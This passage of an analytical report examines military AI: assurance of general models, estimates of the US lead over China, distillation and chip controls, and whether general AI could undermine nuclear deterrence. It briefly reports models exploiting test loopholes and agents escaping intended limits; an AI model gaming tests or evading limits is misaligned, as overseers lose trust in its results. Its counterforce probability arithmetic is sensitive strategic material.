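Frontier models run in data centres. One server with eight advanced AI chips can draw around 10 kilowatts, while a small battery-powered drone flies on a few hundred watts. A unit at the front therefore has to connect to a distant model by radio or satellite, or carry a much smaller one. An enemy can jam the connection or trace the signals to find the unit.

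Two of Michael's examples show why a remote model would often be no help. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a mine-hunting vehicle has to make most of its decisions alone. The space-based interceptors he described to Ernst's subcommittee would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. Headquarters, cyber units and intelligence analysts have fewer of these problems, and will probably benefit from general models first. Test scores for the largest models are a poor guide to how well a small one will work for a soldier.

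### Weak assurance

An army could accept all these limits if it knew how often a system would fail, but for general models it mostly doesn't know. METR does not publish time horizons at a 99% success rate because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even a 1% failure rate is too high for some weapons. A model can also exploit loopholes in a test and earn a score that does not reflect the quality of its work, a problem that made GPT-5.6 Sol difficult to measure.

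Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, asked in January 2026 how the military would validate the accuracy and judgment of the AI it adopts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* notes that Hegseth's AI strategy did not discuss trust between operators and machines. DARPA's AI Forge is funding research on the problem but has published no results.

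How much assurance a system needs depends on its job. If a language model summarises a maintenance manual badly, a mechanic can check the original, so the Pentagon can learn from using the model. A model that sorts drone images needs a known error rate, and analysts need enough time to question its results. An agent that attacks networks needs limits it cannot get around, and the British tests suggest that developers cannot yet guarantee them. For a general system that chooses and attacks targets without a person, testers would have to show that failures are very rare in situations they cannot list in advance. No one has published a method for showing this.

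## The lead of the United States over China and how it is measured

Most estimates from 2026 put the best American AI models four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and some officials say up to a year. People often call this "the lead", but the United States can also be ahead of China in computing power, in how widely its armed forces use AI, and in how well those forces work together. A state can gain in one of these while losing ground in another.

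### Four kinds of lead

A lead in models is the easiest to measure, because anyone can test models that developers have released. It is usually expressed in months.

The United States leads China by much more in computing power than in the quality of its models. It has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, yet the two countries' models are only about six months apart. One reason is that each further improvement takes several times as much computing as the one before. But computing power also determines how many copies of a model a state can run at once. After releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot reportedly stopped taking new subscribers because it could not serve them all, according to Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*. An army that wanted to use thousands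 of AI agents in a campaign could run into the same limit.

Faster military adoption can cancel out a rival's lead in developing models. Suppose an American company releases a model in January and the Pentagon takes nine months to put it into service. A Chinese company releases an equally good model in July, and China's armed forces need only three months. Both militaries would start using the technology in October. The Pentagon releases some figures on the use of GenAI.mil, but China publishes nothing comparable, so outsiders cannot tell which military leads in adoption.

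Integration is the ability of ships, aircraft, sensors and headquarters to share information and act on it together. Software, compatible radios and years of joint exercises all help. The United States recently used Maven in a war, while China last fought a major war in 1979. This experience probably gives American forces an advantage, though China would have less to coordinate over long distances in a war near its own coast.

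Officials who want a larger lead often do not say what kind they mean or how much would be enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country should be and getting no clear answer. She argues that Americans keep describing China as catching up partly because they mistake its resources for useful capabilities and its ambitions for achievements.

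### Estimates of the lead in models

Emil Michael told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May 2026 that the United States had a "six to 12 month lead", The Cipher Brief reports. He did not explain how he arrived at that range, but he referred to the government's latest evaluation and said it showed that the lead had grown by a few months.

The government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It treats AI models like students sitting an exam, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, its chance of success is:

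p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) concluded that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's model scored 800 points on CAISI's scale, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

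Two months later the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company released in June, performed about as well overall as an American model from December 2025 and matched one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only cyber skills. It estimates that the two best open-weight models, both Chinese, trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 small tasks. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

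Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index. It calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In May 2026 it also found that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Michael, May 2026 | The two countries, method not stated | 6–12 months |
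| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones, on cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models with US models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Open-weight models with closed ones, on cyber | 6–7 months |

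### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference comes from what the testers compare. People often use "open-weight" as if it meant "Chinese", but Google, OpenAI and Nvidia have also published open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed.

The choice of tests matters even more. On three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On a private CAISI test that involves rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On tests that DeepSeek selected, its model looked only about two months behind. In its technical paper, however, the company acknowledged a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests, whose questions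 developers may have used in training, understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies that may run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's model on servers it controlled.

The same scores can give different lags, depending on how the months are counted. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, a new one scores 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in August. A tester could compare the Chinese model with the January model and report a lag of seven months, or with the July model and report one month. The tester could also draw a line between the two American scores and report four months, because the line reaches 110 in April. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers a fitted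 line because it neither overstates nor understates the lag, but concedes that it hides sudden jumps.

The lead can also be measured as a percentage difference in model performance. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3%, possibly the same figure rounded. Converting a difference in scores into time requires knowing how fast the scores were rising. If both countries' models solve nearly everything on a test, their scores will be close even if one country's models reached that level a year earlier.

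The Chinese model Kimi K3 shows how easily a single ranking can mislead. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general ranking of text models, and suggested that the American lead might have disappeared. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 could still be excellent for office work.

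All these estimates cover only models that the testers could access. Anthropic has had unreleased models that were stronger than its public ones, and Chinese companies may too. The US government may also publish fewer estimates. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI had lost two leaders since April and why, according to press reports, officials had stopped it from publishing some assessments (Khanna 2026).

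Most of this evidence fits a lag of about six months, give or take two or three. A reported change of a month or two from one release to the next is probably noise.

### What a lead in months means

Time horizons give one way to translate months into ability. If horizons double every four months, a lead of *L* months is a factor of 2^(*L*/4) in the length of task a model can complete:

| Lead | Factor | Chinese horizon if the American one is 16 hours |
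|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 8 hours |
| 8 months | 4 | 4 hours |
| 12 months | 8 | 2 hours |

The factor of two to eight comes from software tasks and is not a ratio of military power. If planning a convoy is a two-hour task, every model in the table can do it at least half the time, and the American model will fail less often. An army also needs lorries, fuel and people who trust the plan.

A lead can grow while its length in months stays the same. If progress sped up in both countries so that time horizons doubled every two months, an eight-month lead would mean a 16-fold difference in time horizons instead of a fourfold one. This is one reason to watch whether AI is speeding up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic.

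### What China's armed forces want from AI

Chinese military doctrine describes three stages in the development of warfare. Mechanised forces depend on engines and firepower, while "informatised" forces depend on networks that collect and share information. In "intelligentised" warfare, AI would interpret that information, suggest decisions and direct unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as on the horizon. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, aims to largely complete its modernisation by 2035.

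PLA strategists see modern war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, networks, commanders and weapons. They want AI to help find and strike the points an opponent's system depends on, such as a communications hub or a few tanker aircraft, before the opponent can adapt. A good command platform with narrow AI could do much of this, and although general AI would help, the doctrine doesn't depend on it.

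Procurement notices are the best public evidence of what the PLA buys. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020. The largest group, about a third, was for autonomous vehicles, and many others were for intelligence analysis and predicting when equipment would need repair. They estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI.

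Civilian firms have a large share of China's military AI market. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages companies and universities to make their technology available to the armed forces. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but about three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were firms that reported no state ownership. Most of those firms were founded after 2010.

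The PLA can also use a commercial model without a contract with its developer. In October 2025 Reuters reported a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Even if true, this shows only that the system was fast, not that its assessments were good.

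Procurement notices are limited as evidence because they leave out most secret purchases and describe what officers want, which may never work. Bresnick, in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), reviewed dozens of Chinese articles whose authors worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. The Pentagon has much the same worries about its own AI.

### Whether Beijing is racing for general AI

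The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission assumed that China was racing to build general AI when it proposed its Manhattan Project. People who agree can point to the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and to a 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that called for attention to "general AI". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said that general AI is his company's goal. But the Chinese phrase for general AI can also mean general-purpose AI, including an ordinary chatbot, so an English translation can make a policy on business software look like a plan to build AI that matches the human mind.

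Others think the government mainly wants to spread applied AI through the economy. Their best evidence is the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which sets targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices in key areas of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials can pursue those targets with existing models. Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which would be odd if China were racing in secret, but publishing helps the companies win users abroad and need not reflect a government decision.

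Both sides may be right, because some Chinese developers are trying to build general AI while the state's published targets are about using AI. The United States has a similar division between its developers and the Pentagon. This division matters less in China, because the state has more power to demand whatever a company develops.

China could be running a secret state programme, and Senator Banks asked whether American intelligence could find one. But such a programme would need a large share of China's scarce advanced chips, which would probably leave companies such as Moonshot short of them. Signs of a real race would include officials concentrating those chips in one laboratory or ordering developers to stop publishing their models.

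### Copying, theft and published weights

A follower can move faster than a leader because it knows what works. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. This is a rough guess, because nobody can observe that scenario, but it suggests that a large part of China's progress depends on American progress.

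Distillation is the most disputed way to follow a leading AI developer. A developer sends many requests to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the best answers. This costs far less than discovering the same abilities through research. The copy need not include the original's safeguards, which was part of Michael's complaint to the Senate. In July 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

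Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyber attacks, so a model distilled from Claude's answers would have few good examples of such attacks to learn from. The Decoder suggests this as one explanation for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. This explanation fits Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.2, which CAISI found to be closer to the American frontier on cyber than overall.

Developers can resist distillation by limiting suspicious accounts and hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning. They cannot stop it completely while selling access to the public, because ordinary use also produces answers that others can copy.

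Theft could erase a lead much faster. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the model itself, while one who stole research notes would still need years of engineering to build it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems for the benefit of China. China is not publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, but a successful theft might well stay secret. Former officials told Congress in July that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

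A developer that publishes its weights gives up any lead the model provided. In 2024 researchers with links to the PLA's Academy of Military Science described a military chatbot they had built on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta's terms banned military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them in China. AISI points out that the developer cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, and that users can remove the safeguards. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so publication currently helps third countries catch up with China more than it helps China catch up with the United States.

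### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. With fewer good chips, Chinese developers can't run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many customers. The controls act slowly, because chips that China already has stay useful for years. They also can't keep good ideas from reaching China, though they can limit how many people there can test them.

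American officials disagree about how strict the controls should be. At the May hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin said she could not understand why the government was letting Nvidia sell China better chips than China could make itself. Michael answered that the White House wanted to sell chips two generations old, so that Chinese programmers would keep using American software and China would have less reason to develop its own chips. He called this a debate within the industry. The argument is weaker if China plans to build its own chips regardless of what the United States sells, because the imported chips would help its developers in the meantime.

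China has also found ways around the controls. Banyan Hill reports that Reuters identified Chinese computing projects worth more than $3.2 billion whose documents called for restricted Nvidia chips. That sum covers whole facilities, some of which do not exist yet. Chinese developers can rent restricted chips in other Asian countries and use them over the internet. The House voted 369–22 in January 2026 to give the Commerce Department more power over such rentals, but by the autumn the Senate had not passed the bill. The department has since tightened its own rules.

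Export controls on chips may have begun to slow Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Z.ai had delayed releases for lack of chips, and suggests that China's lag could reach nine months if American developers also get better at preventing distillation of their models. It gives the best American model's score on a widely used index as 65, and the best Chinese model's as 47. Part of that gap comes from a recent change in how the index is calculated, so it's too early to attribute the gap to the controls.

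China's size also makes its progress hard to stop. Moonshot had the country's best model in CAISI's tests in November 2025, DeepSeek took its place in April 2026, and Z.ai and then Moonshot moved ahead over the summer. A measure that held back only one of these companies would make little difference to how far China lags behind the United States.

### States without a leading developer

Every other state has to choose how far to depend on the United States or China. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) define the term as how far a nation independently controls its AI technology. They propose measuring it with two shares, one for computing power and one for frontier models. A country that runs 80% of its AI on its own computers but has developed none of the models would score 0.8 on computing and 0 on models. They compare such a country to an air force that buys foreign jets and can't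 build replacements.

European countries mostly buy their AI from the United States. France has gone furthest towards an alternative with Mistral, a Paris company whose models are useful but behind the frontier. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use them. The European Union wants to raise €20 billion for very large AI data centres. That is about 3% of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026 alone, so it is unlikely to produce a leading developer by itself. Much of Google DeepMind is in Britain, but Google owns it. The British government has instead built up AISI, which tests some American models before release.

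An ally that depends on American AI takes little risk while relations are good, but the US government could order American companies to stop serving a foreign army. In February 2026 it told its own agencies to stop using Claude. An ally would have less chance than Anthropic did of challenging such an order in an American court.

Russia has fewer choices because sanctions make advanced chips hard to obtain and many of its engineers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Its main developers, Sberbank and Yandex, are well behind the frontier, and Yandex trained one of its flagship models starting from Alibaba's published Qwen weights. At the end of 2024 President Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. Yet Russia has more experience of using narrow AI in combat than almost any other state, and in this respect it may be ahead of many countries that buy the best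 models, even though it has no frontier model of its own. Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone was finding targets with a small computer built around an Nvidia chip.

A smaller state can now download an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and keep it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. The model would be perhaps half a year behind the frontier, which matters little for translation or maintenance records. Running it can be cheaper too. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the comparable American models. But the state would still depend on someone else to publish the next version, and it could not easily rule out hidden flaws in a model whose training it never saw.

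A domestic frontier model would cost most of these states far more than it was worth. A sensible defence ministry would probably buy the best model it could get, keep an open-weight one ready in case the supplier cut off access, and invest in secure computers and people who can test both models.

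## Whether general AI would give a decisive military advantage

General AI could plausibly give a state a large military advantage, but there is much less reason to expect a decisive one. A decisive military advantage is superiority great enough to defeat or coerce any rival, including one with nuclear weapons, at acceptable cost. The argument that general AI would provide it has five premises:

1. General AI would greatly speed up research.
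2. Faster research would produce weapons or defences that outclass existing ones.
3. The leading state would have them before its rivals could copy or counter them.
4. They would stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.
5. The leader could use them, or threaten to, while its advantage lasted.

All five premises have to be true, so someone who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

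Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects states with superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over states without it. He makes this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, but concedes that "many frictions" could slow things down.

Jim Mitre of RAND is more cautious. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he lists what general AI might do:

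- suddenly provide a "wonder weapon", such as a cyber attack that cripples an enemy's defences in one blow
- shift the balance of power more broadly as armed forces adopt it
- teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons
- act with enough independence to become a threat itself
- make the world less stable while states and companies race to build it

Mitre, who says only that these developments might happen, describes two that are relevant to whether one state could dominate the others: a wonder weapon and a shift in power.

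*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that general AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if military capability leapt ahead very quickly and the new capability undermined nuclear deterrence. The paper treats superintelligence as the clearest case. If general AI instead spread gradually through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, Katzke and Futerman think other states could probably keep up. An AI that only matched skilled people could give such an advantage only if millions of copies were at work or it quickly designed something better than itself.

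### Faster research

Research depends on skilled people, and general AI would be a cheap substitute for many of them. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers gave at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. METR's study of Anthropic is early evidence that AI can speed up at least one kind of research.

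AI research happens mostly on computers, while weapons engineers have to build and test hardware. If a new weapon takes four years to design and six to build and test, making the design work ten times faster only cuts the total from ten years to 6.4.

AI's effect on science in general is also uncertain. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) found very few measurements of this effect and no sound way to project it. They quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down. If AI makes a wrong theory's predictions more accurate, researchers may keep the theory for longer.

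AI could also shorten the trials by improving simulations or running many experiments at once, and robots might eventually do the construction. Some speed-up is therefore likely, and this is the most plausible of the five premises. A tenfold speed-up in military research is much more speculative.

### Better weapons

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that better technology wins wars is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the US-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. He thinks superintelligence could let a state make a century of military progress in less than a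 decade.

The comparison leaves out some of the coalition's other advantages. Its aircraft had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began, its troops were far better trained, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Stephen Biddle, a military analyst, argued in 1996 that the technology did so much damage because Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly.

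James Fearon, a political scientist, makes a more general objection in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that if people can assume AI has any ability that physics allows, they can always imagine a threat that nobody could answer. He suggests some limits on what AI can do. If a general picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result before the order goes out. Nor can AI reliably predict a complicated event that has never happened before, because much of the necessary information isn't available to anyone.

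These limits rule out perfect foresight but still allow for much better sensors, missiles or software. Rendall and colleagues also reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to imagine before modern medicine. It would be surprising if a large increase in research produced no important weapons. We can only guess which weapons it would produce, and the rest of the argument depends on the answer.

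### Keeping the advantage long enough

If military research ran ten times as fast, the present American lead of roughly six months in AI models would be worth five years of progress at today's pace. A gap as large as the one Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War would require a lead of two or three years. He mostly has leads of that length in mind, but he thinks a few months could be enough if AI were improving itself very rapidly.

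IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a short lead could grow. Once one side has automated AI research, each generation of its models produces a better one, and the gap widens. The leader could use its lead to interfere with rival projects while building up its economy and then its armed forces.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the gains came gradually, other states could also develop superintelligence and stay roughly level. A rival might also steal the leader's work. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

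The time it takes to build physical weapons could also limit the leader's advantage. Suppose the leader designs a new weapon in January 2030 and takes four years to put it into service. Its rival copies the design in July 2030 and also takes four years. The leader then has the weapon to itself for only six months, and the rival has had four years to prepare a defence. If the rival's factories are slightly faster, the leader may never have the weapon to itself.

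A lead of months matters most in cyber attack, because software weapons need no factory. To gain an advantage from new ships, missiles or interceptors, the leader would need to be several years ahead or build them much faster than its rival.

### How nuclear forces survive an attack

Nuclear retaliation is the hardest test for the argument that general AI would give a decisive military advantage. Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie Endowment researcher, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, it could give a state an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate others. If it did not, even a very weak state could keep a strong one out.

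Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads than the United States. Yet its weapons make an invasion too dangerous, and American pressure has not stopped its nuclear programme. Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win because it cares more about the outcome.

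To deter a nuclear attack, a state needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering such an attack. States protect that capability in several ways.

A nuclear-powered missile submarine hides under water, where it can stay for months. Light and most radio waves travel badly through seawater, so hunters mainly listen for submarines, and modern ones are very quiet. The crew can receive orders by very-low-frequency radio without sending any signal that would give away their position.

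Missile launchers on trucks keep moving. A missile fired from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive. In that time a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can go 20 kilometres in any direction the roads allow, so it could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,250 square kilometres. The attacker has to track the launcher the whole time and redirect the missile in flight, or use enough warheads to cover the area.

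Command systems can send orders by buried cable, satellite, aircraft and several kinds of radio, so an attacker has to cut every route. Some states also prepare for the death of their leaders. British prime ministers write sealed letters instructing submarine commanders on what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system known as the "dead hand".

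### A calculation with twelve submarines

Suppose a state has twelve missile submarines at sea, and an attacker finds each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finding all twelve is *p*¹²:

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all twelve | Chance that at least one escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 72% |
| 95% | 54% | 46% |
| 99% | 89% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1% |

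A single surviving American missile submarine could destroy dozens of cities in retaliation, because each carries roughly 90 nuclear warheads. Even if an attacker had a 99% chance of finding each submarine, there would be an 11% risk that at least one survived to retaliate.

The attacker also has to destroy the submarines it finds. If it has a 99% chance of finding each submarine and a 95% chance of sinking each one it finds, its chance of eliminating all twelve falls to about 48%.

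The calculation changes a lot if the detections are not independent. Suppose the attacker has a new sensor with a 95% chance of working against every submarine, and that otherwise some flaw makes it work against none. The chance of finding any given submarine is still 95%, but the chance of finding all twelve rises from 54% to 95%, and in the remaining 5% of cases all twelve survive.

A single breakthrough, such as a sensor that detects every submarine of a certain design, is therefore more dangerous than steady improvement in ordinary submarine hunting, but it is also a bigger gamble. The defender can reduce the danger by varying its forces so that no one sensor can find them all. This is one reason to keep bombers and land-based missiles as well as submarines.

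The size of the fleet matters too. Britain and France have four missile submarines each and normally keep at least one at sea. Submarines in port are easy to locate, so if only one is on patrol, an attacker with a 95% chance of finding it has a 95% chance of finding them all.

### Whether AI could defeat those protections

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably give a decisive military advantage. He expects better sensors to reveal even the quietest submarines and mobile launchers, and suggests that millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large lead in AI could threaten the present balance. Pimpale notes that a successful first strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours.

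The worry about submarines has some basis. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors can pick up very small disturbances. But the sensors have to be kept extremely cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues report that AI is showing promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but has not yet produced a confirmed breakthrough.

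They also estimate how faster science could affect the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040. On its first patrol, the last of the twelve would face sensors decades ahead of anything its designers expected it to encounter in its lifetime.

Defenders may be slow to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade.

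Fearon thinks the attacker's task is harder than any of this suggests. A disarming attack has thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles and people, and nearly all of them have to work at the same moment. Nobody can rehearse the whole operation, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can make the task harder at little cost by adding decoys. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be impossible for any computer.

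The defender also has many options that don't require new submarines, such as keeping more bombers in the air or hiding weapons in new places. A colleague of Fearon's suggested that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. A desperate state might even smuggle nuclear weapons into its rival's cities in advance.

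However, the attacker can test some of the parts. A navy can try a new sensor on its own submarines, then see how well the sensor tracks foreign ones in peacetime. If the navy keeps a breakthrough secret, the defender won't know it needs to adapt. Several of Fearon's countermeasures, especially the smuggled bombs, would also make an accident or a war more likely.

AI could make a disarming attack less hopeless than it is today, especially against a small, carelessly run force. An attacker would need several breakthroughs at once, all kept secret, to be confident of disarming a large and varied force, and there is no public sign of any of them.

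### Using the advantage in time

A state with a temporary advantage has to use it before it disappears. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), believers in dominance expect the leader to make its lead permanent by shutting down every other advanced AI programme, by threats or by force. Aschenbrenner hopes for a peaceful version, in which the United States offers its rivals a share of the benefits once they can see that they have lost.

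A threat works only if the other side believes it, and proving that a secret ability exists may let the other side counter it. Suppose a state tells a rival the exact positions of all the rival's submarines. The rival can then move them, disperse its other weapons or prepare to launch on the first warning. If the state keeps the ability secret, it cannot threaten anyone with it.

The leader would also have to trust its own plan, knowing it could lose its cities if the plan failed. Its AI might forecast a 98% chance of success, but nobody could check that number against past cases, because there are none.

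The American monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949 shows how hard it can be to use a technical lead to make other states obey. The United States did not force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948. This was partly because the United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

Aschenbrenner could reply that those early bombs were not decisive in his sense because they could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, whereas a state with superintelligence might be able to disarm its rival while suffering almost no harm. That is fair, but it makes the last premise depend entirely on the one about nuclear retaliation. A leader whose rival could still destroy several cities would probably hesitate to use even a very large advantage.

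### Cyber attack

A cyber attack fits the argument best, because frontier models are skilled with software. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike". A state with a great many AI hackers working around the clock might find flaws in an enemy's air defences, logistics and communications, and exploit them all on the same day.

A cyberattack on a nuclear command system would probably do only temporary damage. Fearon notes that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons, or overthrow the government, before the owner repaired the system. States already keep much of this equipment separate from other networks and could do so more thoroughly, which helps but does not guarantee protection. The Stuxnet program, probably carried in on USB sticks, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 although they were not connected to the internet.

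Defenders can use the same AI models to find flaws in their own software, and they have the advantage of access to the source code. But military software is often old and slow to update, so an attacker could have months to exploit flaws that the defender knows about but hasn't yet fixed.

Fearon adds that cyber attacks might make both sides more careful, because commanders who suspect that an enemy is inside their systems cannot be sure that any complicated operation will work. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that doesn't know an enemy has compromised its systems may instead enter a crisis too confidently, and that both sides may expect to win.

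### Missile defence

In April 2024 Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel, and Israel and its allies said they had intercepted 99% of them. Aschenbrenner cites this as a sign of what better technology could do. However, around half of the weapons were slow drones, and even a 99% interception rate would let through three of 300 nuclear warheads, which could kill millions of people.

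Numbers could make up for imperfect interceptors. Suppose an interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting a warhead and the defender fires four at each one. A warhead then gets through with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Against 90 warheads from one surviving submarine, the chance of stopping them all is:

0.9984⁹⁰ ≈ 0.87

Missile defence would therefore be most dangerous in combination with a first strike. In the example with twelve submarines and a 95% chance of destroying each, the attacker had a 54% chance of escaping retaliation. With this defence against the survivors, the chance rises to about 92%:

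(0.95 + 0.05 × 0.87)¹² ≈ 0.92

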